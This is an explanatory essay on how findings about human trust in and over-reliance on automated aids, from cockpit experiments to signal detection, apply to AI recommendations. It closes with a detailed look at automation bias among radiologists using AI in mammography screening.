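# Why Findings on Trust in Automation Do Not Transfer Simply to AI Recommendations

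## What earlier research on trust in automation found

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people use, check or ignore a machine that does part of a job for them. Their field is part of human factors psychology, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described how automation meant to make work more efficient can complicate it. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025), the first study devoted to trust in automation came in 1987, when Muir proposed a model of how people adjust their use of decision aids. Psychologists then ran experiments with simulated cockpits, factory controllers, navigation aids and collision alarms. Today people also take advice from AI. A model trained on scans may give the probability that a patient has cancer, and a large language model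 (LLM, an AI model that produces text, as in a chatbot) may write a paragraph about what the patient should do next. Researchers disagree about how far the older findings apply to such advice.

Most of the older experiments used a structured task, in which the experimenter lists the possible states and correct responses in advance and can check them against reliable instruments. For example, an experimenter who programs two simulated aircraft knows whether they will pass within three miles of each other. The ground truth, or the correct answer used to judge advice, is therefore available immediately. The experimenter can also set the automated aid's reliability, the share of occasions on which it is right, and watch what people do when it is 60% or 95%. By contrast, nobody sets the reliability of a chatbot's answer to a new question, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis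 was right.

### What the terms mean

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, defines trust as a person's attitude that an aid will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does with the aid's output. Trust and reliance do not always match. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to set it up, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. So a questionnaire about trust is fairly weak evidence of what people will do.

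More trust isn't always better. Designers want appropriate reliance, which means that people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the name misuse to relying on automation too much, and disuse to ignoring automation that would have helped. Lee and See describe cases of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of the automation.

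Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person follows an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes the two errors it usually produces. A pharmacist makes an omission error if they overlook a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert. They make a commission error if they change a correct prescription on the software's wrong advice, even though the patient's chart contradicts that advice.

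Complacency means checking an aid too rarely because it has worked well so far. Psychologists have not settled how it relates to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that both come from the same mechanisms of attention and decision. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), distinguish them by the aid's mistake, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. Romeo and Conti use the words interchangeably. The distinction is useful in practice because the remedies may differ. Someone who never looks at the instruments needs a reason to look, while someone who looks and still defers to the aid needs a reason to believe them.

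### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alarm is right when it sounds for a real event (a hit) or stays silent when nothing is wrong (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it stays silent during a real event (a miss) or sounds when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of sorting, separates two properties of the alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the alarm distinguishes events from non-events, and a d′ of zero means it does no better than chance. The threshold is the amount of evidence that triggers the alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires better sensitivity.

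An experiment from 2007 shows how much a single reliability figure can hide. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft on a conflict course. An alert helped them. It judged 80 aircraft in each condition and was right about 60 of them, whichever threshold the experimenters chose:

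| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| Reliability | 75% | 75% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 78% | 72% |
| Share of silences that were correct | 71% | 82% |

The share of alarms that are correct is the aid's positive predictive value. The lower threshold reduced it, and the pilots followed the alert less readily, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Yet their accuracy and tracking both improved. Wickens and Colcombe had expected something like this for the tracking, since a pilot who can rely on the aid to sound when there is a conflict doesn't have to keep glancing at the traffic. However, about half the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflict course, a far higher share than in real traffic. When real events are rare, a low threshold yields mostly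 false alarms, and in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false.

People seem to learn about false alarms and misses separately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking as the alarms' predictive value rose (a regression slope of 0.74). They also more often accepted silence without checking as it became more dependable (0.89). When the aid did worse, they cross-checked it more. This is roughly what a sensible person would do, but it is possible only if people can find out afterwards which alarms were false.

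### How trust rises and falls

Trust tends to follow the reliability that people observe, with a lag. In the simulated process plants that Lee and See review, a fault lowered operators' trust most at first and had a smaller effect afterwards, and trust recovered gradually once the fault was gone. A first-order differential equation describes this pattern, with trust moving towards its new level at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. A time-series model of this kind explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. That is a very good fit by the standards of psychology, but these operators could see how the plant was performing.

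However, an automated aid's bad behaviour affects trust more than its good behaviour, and early experience affects trust more than later experience. When an unreliable aid improves, people trust it less than its later performance justifies, but trust holds up better when a reliable aid gets worse. This is partly because operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done, so they miss the evidence that could correct their distrust.

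Predictability affects trust about as much as the size of an error does. A small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large fault that was always the same, and people kept using automation when they knew about its fault beforehand. Self-confidence also affects trust. When a car's navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in a strange one. Consistent with these findings, Lee and See found no single level of reliability at which trust collapses, and the estimates they collected were 90%, 70% and 60%.

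Earlier research found that people sometimes underuse good automation, as well as sometimes trusting it too much. In a highly structured task, McCarley (2020) gave people a detection aid with a d′ of 3, which means being right about 93% of the time at a neutral threshold when events and non-events are equally common. The aid also stated how certain it was. People still strongly underused it. Their performance with the aid was poor, close to that of the least efficient model McCarley used for comparison, and they used its help much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

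### When an aid helps and when it hurts

People catch almost all of an automated system's failures when their only job is to watch it, but they miss many more when they also have other work and the system is highly reliable. Lee and See report that this finding, from flight-simulator experiments of the early 1990s, held up when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rarer faults.

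Moray objected to calling this complacency. A person who seldom checks a dependable aid may be dividing their attention correctly, because checking takes time from other work and failures are few. To show that someone checks too little, a researcher has to establish how much checking would have been right. That depends on how serious a missed failure would be and on how much time and effort it takes to find out whether a piece of advice is right. A glance at a gauge takes a second or so. An earlier review that Romeo and Conti draw on found that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its work is harder to verify.

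The best-known number in the field is 70%, the reliability below which an imperfect aid was more likely to harm people's performance than improve it. It comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who gathered 16 studies in which people did a task both with and without such an aid. They scored 35 comparisons from −2 (clear harm) to 2 (clear benefit) and fitted a straight line of score against reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 0.75 and add that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore its advice.

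This threshold is less certain than its fame suggests. In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis with 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. All nine comparisons in which the aid did harm came from two studies by one research group, and all nine involved an aided task that was not the person's main one. Without those two studies, the line has no crossing point. Individual results also varied widely. In an artificial visual search, with nothing else to do, people were helped greatly by an aid that was right 67% of the time. In a simulated flight, an aid that was right 60% of the time and prone to false alarms hurt them almost as much.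 Neither the hit rate nor the positive predictive value reliably predicted whether an aid would help.

So 70% is a reasonable rule of thumb for a busy person with a simple alarm, and I would not carry it much further.

 Applying it to AI advice would also require a reliability figure in the first place, and so an agreed ground truth.

How well people perform with automation depends on how much of the task it does, as well as how often it is right. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Across 18 pooled experiments that compared smaller with larger amounts of automation, routine performance improved as the amount increased (an average rank correlation of 0.51). But the more that was automated, the worse people performed when they had to take the task back after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine experiments). The trade-off looked steepest where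 automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation there was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure comes from only two experiments. A chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital is choosing the action, which is the riskier kind of automation.

### Is AI advice a new kind of object?

Wong and colleagues reviewed work from 1995 to June 2025. They argue that traditional automation follows rules that can be written out in full, so people can base their trust on its predictability, whereas AI learns from data, adapts and sometimes acts in ways that are hard to interpret. They call the older research approach, which varied failure rates and measured how people responded, "less adequate" for AI. They also report that publications on trust in AI outnumbered those on trust in automation for the first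 time in 2024, by 264 to 214. These counts reflect researchers' interest and are not evidence that users behave differently.

The argument that AI differs because it learns also applies to fewer systems than it seems to. If the maker of a diagnostic model locks it before sale, the model doesn't adapt to the doctor who uses it, even if it learned its rules from data. Opacity and the pattern of errors are better candidates for real differences. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that people forgive an AI system's random errors sooner than its systematic ones, whereas Lee and See reported that erratic faults damaged trust more than constant ones. These findings suggest opposite patterns, but they don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns how fast trust recovers and the second how far it falls.

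In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory argue that earlier theory about trust in automation still applies to AI. They keep Lee and See's three grounds for trust: performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add an account of how a person turns cues from a machine-learning system into perceptions, then attitudes, then behaviour. On this view, the theory can accommodate an opaque model as a system that offers few cues about process. General beliefs about machines shape a person's first impression and lose influence as the person learns more about the particular system.

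Lee and See's text partly supports this position. Their definition of automation covers AI advice, since it includes any technology that actively selects data, transforms information or makes decisions. They also held that trust matters more where nobody can fully understand the system than in well-structured, stable settings. If so, trust should be more important with a chatbot than with a collision alarm. But the Air Force model is a set of propositions for others to test, and its worked example is an image classifier that labels a picture of a civilian aeroplane, which anyone can check at a glance.

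Romeo and Conti offer the broadest experimental evidence of the three, with 35 studies from January 2015 to April 2025 and 19,774 participants. They confirm some earlier findings on automation bias and add influences that the older work had little reason to consider, such as how much users know about AI and how complicated its explanations are. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate, and some reinforced misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into verification reduced complacency. These results fit both views, because a new influence on an old bias could mean a new phenomenon or just another cause of the old one. Because the review selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, it can't show how common over-reliance is or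 whether disuse is the larger problem.

Much of the disagreement concerns feedback. The older findings describe people who could eventually see whether the aid had been right. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers may never learn whether the advice was good. The Air Force researchers can say that their model already covers this patient, whose trust will depend on general beliefs about machines until better information arrives, though for some AI advice it may never arrive.

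## The flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s

People who miss a fault while using an automated aid might have missed it without the aid too. To find out whether the aid made them careless, researchers have to compare them with people who face the same events without it. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA ran such an experiment in the late 1990s. The trade publication Aviation Today called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

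*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol aligned with a moving circle. Meanwhile, they had to respond to 100 events. They pressed one of two buttons when the aircraft passed a red or blue marker on a map (22 events), a gauge's own button when that gauge entered a red zone (56 events), and a reset button when three gauges entered red zones at the same time (22 events). A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who didn't look in time missed the event.

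Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and told them what to do. The researchers had scripted its messages rather than using AI, so that it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka describes it as 94% reliable at giving notice and 94% reliable at giving instructions, so it was right on 88 events out of 100. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and they told everyone that the gauges and the map were always right.

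| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Omission errors on the 6 events where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Commission errors on the 6 events where the aid was wrong | 3.92 | not possible |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. General inattention can't explain a gap that large. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

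Yet the aid helped overall, since its users gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the journal version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) stressed that the students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong, but the totals in the NASA report show that the students with the aid did better overall.

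Whether the aid helped overall depended on how rarely it failed. Its users gained about 0.13 of a correct response on each event it handled properly and lost about 0.52 on each event it got wrong. At those rates, the benefit would vanish if the aid erred on roughly one event in five, a reliability of about 80%. That is above the 70% rule of thumb from Wickens and Dixon's review. However, the calculation assumes that people would check a less reliable aid no more than a more reliable one, and Schuler's pooled experiments suggest that they would check it more.

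The figure of 0.18 probably makes the students who had no aid look more accurate than they were. On the six silent events, the researchers counted any button press, right or wrong, as a sign that the student had noticed something. By that rule these students were nearly perfect, although they got about 16 of the 88 ordinary events wrong. But the researchers applied the same rule to both groups, so the comparison between them is still valid.

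### Doubting the aid and following it

After the flights, the students estimated, on average, that the aid had given notice of about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions had been correct. Both estimates were too low, yet the students had still followed the aid into error. Lowering trust may therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Researchers still discuss what kind of failing this is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) considers one explanation based on mental shortcuts and another based on excessive trust. The students' estimates fit the mental-shortcut explanation better.

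Differences between individual students complicate this. The more often a student thought the aid had given a wrong instruction, the fewer wrong instructions that student had followed (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text states the reverse, but the figures in the accompanying table support this reading. The correlation doesn't show that doubt led students to check the gauges, though, because a student who checked them would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and so reported more of them afterwards. In the table's strongest correlation (0.66), students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors.

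Moray's objection to the idea of complacency applies here too, since every glance at a gauge took attention away from the joystick. If the aided students were sensibly saving effort, they should have steered better or found the work easier. Skitka found no significant difference in either. This is weak evidence against Moray, because a study of 80 students could miss a small benefit, but it suggests that the students gained little by checking less.

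### Six conditions that make the result easy to interpret

Six conditions let the experimenters count errors without any argument about what an error was. The first three concern the task, and the last three the advice.

1. There was a closed list of events. The students knew from their training everything that could happen, and the researchers knew everything that did happen, so they could count every miss.
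2. Each event had one correct response. Nobody could defend a different button as a reasonable judgement.
3. The students had an infallible and cheap check. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right, and both were on the same screen as the aid's messages. Following the aid against them was therefore always a mistake, and usually one that a glance would have prevented.
4. The aid had a fixed reliability. The researchers set it in advance, which is why it is possible to say that an estimate of 81% was too low.
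5. There was only one aid. No second adviser disagreed with it, so a student could follow the advice or not, and never had to choose between advisers.
6. The aid's output was simply right or wrong. It told the student to press a particular button. It never gave a probability, or a paragraph in which some sentences were correct and others weren't.

*Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes between correspondence and coherence, which helps to explain why the third condition matters so much. Correspondence means that a judgement matches the world. It is the test for a pilot who judges by eye when to turn towards the runway, combining cues that may each mislead. Coherence means that the pilot has used all the relevant data consistently, and it is the test for a pilot who reads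 exact data from electronic displays. In the student experiment, coherence guaranteed correspondence, because anyone who read the instruments and acted on them was right. With a fallible instrument, a person could use all the information properly and still be wrong.

### Crews of two

Skitka's next experiment tested an obvious remedy, adding a second person. It kept all six conditions and used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

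Out of six possible errors of each type, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either. If two people each independently missed about three events in ten, both would miss the same event less than one time in ten. People often put in less effort in groups than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Skitka had suggested beforehand that this might keep a second person from helping. The co-pilots' arithmetic may also have mattered, since it gave them something else to look at.

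The same experiment tested different instructions. Some students were told that they could check the aid's messages, others that they must, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither the prompt nor the order to check had any effect. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but it didn't reduce omission errors. This may be because trained people can become suspicious of a wrong instruction but have nothing to react to when the aid is silent.

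### When the gauges can be wrong too

The report's last three studies were questionnaires, not simulations, and they dropped the infallible check. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90%, 80% or 50% each) and the distance to the nearest airport. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1.

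The average score was 0.01, so the students as a group didn't favour the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference. Individual students varied, however. The most common scores were 0.33, for students who chose the computer 12 times out of 18, and −0.33, for those who chose the gauges 12 times out of 18.

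Following the more reliable source is the right policy here, as a little probability theory shows. Suppose that exactly one engine is failing, that the two sources err independently, and that the computer is right with probability c and the gauges with probability g. When they disagree, the odds that the computer is right are:

(odds beforehand) × c/(1 − c) × (1 − g)/g

Either engine is equally likely to fail, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 1. When a computer that is 90% reliable disagrees with gauges that are 80% reliable, the odds that the computer is right are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1. The computer is right in about 69% of these cases, so the student should follow it.

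In the other two questionnaires, one source reported a problem and the other reported none. In one, 69 students imagined driving home at night when either the car's computer or its gauges indicated engine trouble. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Again the students showed no overall preference for the computer (averages of −0.01 and 0.04). But they tended to side with whichever source called for action, even when it was the less reliable one. In the reactor study they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when those indicated a fault (−0.38). The tendency was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car study it disappeared when the driver would have to stop in a dangerous neighbourhood.

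Skitka calls this an action bias and treats it as a departure from rational choice. That judgement seems too quick, because reactors rarely overheat. If the chance of overheating were one in a thousand, a 90% reliable computer would be right in only about one in 445 of the alarms that 80% reliable gauges contradicted, even though it is more reliable than the gauges. Shutting down could still be the right decision if a release of radioactivity would be several hundred times worse than a needless blackout. The students knew roughly what was at stake, but the questionnaire didn't tell them how common the fault was, so nobody can say which answer was correct. When the check is fallible, the second condition can fail along with the third.

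These studies show that the older research did cover uncertain sources and sources that disagree, but only in a mild form. The students always chose between two actions, had only one aid, and were given each source's reliability as a number. None of them had the harder task of working out for themselves how far to believe each source.

### Whether people look

Skitka used the questionnaires to choose between two explanations of commission errors. People might see the contradicting gauge and give it too little weight, or they might never look at it. Students who had both sources in front of them didn't favour the computer, so Skitka concluded that people in the simulator hadn't looked at the gauge. This was good news for designers, because it is easier to make a gauge more noticeable than to change how people weigh evidence.

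Later experiments support only half of that conclusion. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students had to click on a reading to see it, so the computer recorded what they had checked. In the first experiment, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened every one. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it had not.

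In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six hadn't checked fully. Four had opened everything they needed but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was far too low. Only one student understood the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with Skitka's conclusion that people seldom see the evidence and overrule it. The results also show that opening the right display doesn't ensure that a person checks it properly, so a record of clicks can make the checking look better than it was.

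The same experiment tested how people respond after seeing the aid fail. Of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before, nine accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier failure. Students' stated trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. Because students kept checking even after their trust recovered, the mismatch between trust and reliance was the reverse of the one in Skitka's experiment.

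### Airline pilots and a false fire message

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues also tested professional airline pilots, in a study published in 1998, because students in a laboratory have little training and little at stake. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the aircraft's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

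The pilots broke a rule they had stated themselves, which already took the danger of a fire into account. This weakens the defence, similar to one for the reactor questionnaire, that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing an engine. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier and colleagues call this phantom memory and explain it as a tendency to see what one expects to see. Manzey's students misreported the nitrogen flow in a similar way. People asked afterwards why they followed an aid may therefore sincerely describe checks that never turned up any evidence.

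More experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias. Riley had found in 1994 that experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automation after it had failed. Mosier and colleagues suggest that experts are used to recognising a situation at a glance, which works when they look out of the window but can mislead them when the information is spread over several electronic displays.

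The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their decisions. They told one group that they would monitor its use of the automation and ask the pilots to justify it in an interview. They told the other group that the computer that recorded data had broken down, and they turned the video camera away. The two groups did not perform significantly differently. In a similar experiment with students, published in 2000, making people accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance reduced both kinds of error without slowing them down. Perhaps airline pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so the announcement added little. Regardless of group, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to have double-checked the automation, and they made fewer omission errors.

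## AI scores in reading mammograms and chest X-rays

The aid in Skitka's simulator gave plain instructions, which participants could check by glancing at a gauge. An AI model that reads medical images produces a score for how suspicious an image looks, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before anyone acts on it. Radiologists who disagree with the model can't check it that quickly. In breast screening, the answer may come from a biopsy weeks later or from a cancer that appears two years later.

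### From a score to a flag

Most of these models are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters and combine the results into a score. During training, a computer compares the model's scores with doctors' diagnoses and adjusts the filters to reduce the error. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Vara MG, which German radiologists used in a study called PRAIM. The company Vara trained it on more than two million images to find signs of cancer in breast X-rays (mammograms). The software scores each image, takes account of the woman's earlier mammograms if there are any, and gives the whole examination a number from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).

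The radiologists saw labels instead of this number. One model screened for clearly normal examinations and another for highly suspicious ones, each with its own threshold. The developers set the thresholds using older German data so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal, raise an alert on about 1.5%, and leave the rest unlabeled.

Changing a model's threshold can make it either miss more cancers or raise more false alarms. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported a study in which an AI system sorted women by their risk of cancer. If doctors had recalled only the women at elevated risk for further tests, the system would have caught 74.4% of the cancers and recalled 14.0% of the women. If they had also recalled those at intermediate risk, it would have caught 94.0% of the cancers but recalled 41.8% of the women. The radiologists caught 88.6% and recalled 7.2%.

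A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. When 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tried Google's mammography AI, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). Updates can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A radiologist who has learned from experience what a 10 means may have to relearn it after an update.

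A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. A calibrated probability matches how often the event occurs, so 70% of the examinations given a 70% chance of cancer do have cancer. Suppose a model scores every cancer 0.9 and every healthy breast 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly, even though a breast scored 0.8 has no chance of having cancer. Conversely, if 0.6% of women in a screening programme have cancer, a model that gave every woman a 0.6% chance would be well calibrated but useless for identifying which women have it.

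### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate, which is how common a condition is among the cases examined, is very low in breast screening. PRAIM found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a systematic review, gives a range of 6.4 to 7.1 per 1,000 for studies that counted only cancers found at screening.

Consider an aid that examines 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%. In medicine, sensitivity means the share of cancers that the aid flags (the hit rate, not the d′ of signal detection theory), and specificity means the share of healthy women it leaves unflagged. On average, the results are:

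| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 5.4 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| No flag | 0.6 | 934.4 | 935.0 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Only 5.4 of the 65 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 8%. The general formula, with p for the base rate, is:

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

This aid gives the right answer for about 940 of the 1,000 women, so its reliability is 94%. About 94% of the instructions from Skitka's monitoring aid were also right, so a student who followed one without checking would nearly always have been right. But a radiologist who recalled every flagged woman would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Reliability is also a poor guide here because an aid that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.4% of the time.

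The flag is still a good reason to look at the images again, because a woman's chance of having cancer is 0.6% before a flag and about 8% after one. The value of a flag also depends on how common cancer is among the women examined. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer. If the aid in the example examined those women, about 94% of its flags would be right. Radiologists who take part in such experiments may learn to respond to flags in a way that would be wrong at work. They may also search differently. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cancers as cancers become rarer.

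PRAIM shows how radiologists respond to alerts that are usually wrong. They read each examination first, and the software showed an alert only if they had found nothing suspicious. The alert appeared 2,233 times. The radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, or about 9% of all the women for whom an alert appeared. The true share may be higher, because some of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may also have had cancer. Based on research on cockpit alarms, one would expect a cry-wolf effect, and the radiologists did reject about half of the alerts. But they did not dismiss them lightly, spending a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the alert, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label.

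### Radiologists who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known laboratory study of its subject. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but had actually been chosen by the researchers. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

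| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection here, unlike in the engine-fire study with airline pilots, possibly because experienced radiologists judge the same kind of image with and without the aid. The comparison is weak, though, because the most experienced group had only five radiologists.

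The radiologists also rejected some correct suggestions. The system's suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 test mammograms. If the rates in the table held across those 40, the inexperienced radiologists read about 62% of them correctly, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Because they rejected correct suggestions as well as accepting wrong ones, a warning to be more sceptical might not have helped them.

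These percentages compare mammograms that came with right suggestions to mammograms that came with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have read the same mammograms alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a radiologist would see from a system in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

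A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did compare reading with and without AI. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI in 2024 and 2025. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system from Lunit, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score of up to 100. The researchers had picked cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is the same omission error seen in the flight simulator, here made by experts using a commercial system.

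The false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers' specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%, so they made fewer mistakes when the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast than when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes one healthy woman whose mammogram six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without AI, but only two with it. The software had marked three regions, with a highest score of 35 out of 100. Perhaps the readers took the low score as reassurance, which they could not have done with a plain alarm. If so, a graded score can prevent some of the commission errors that a wrong category produced in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. This explanation is untested, though, and every reader worked without AI first, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the cases before.

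### AI in two screening programmes

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could be used to determine which mammograms need two readers and which need one. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading or to reading with Transpara version 1.7, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious regions for the radiologists.

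Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. But if they had relied too heavily on the software, they would also have missed cancers it missed, and those would have shown up later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

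Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) presents this result as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) points out that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI did not greatly increase interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of up to 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers but not a small one.

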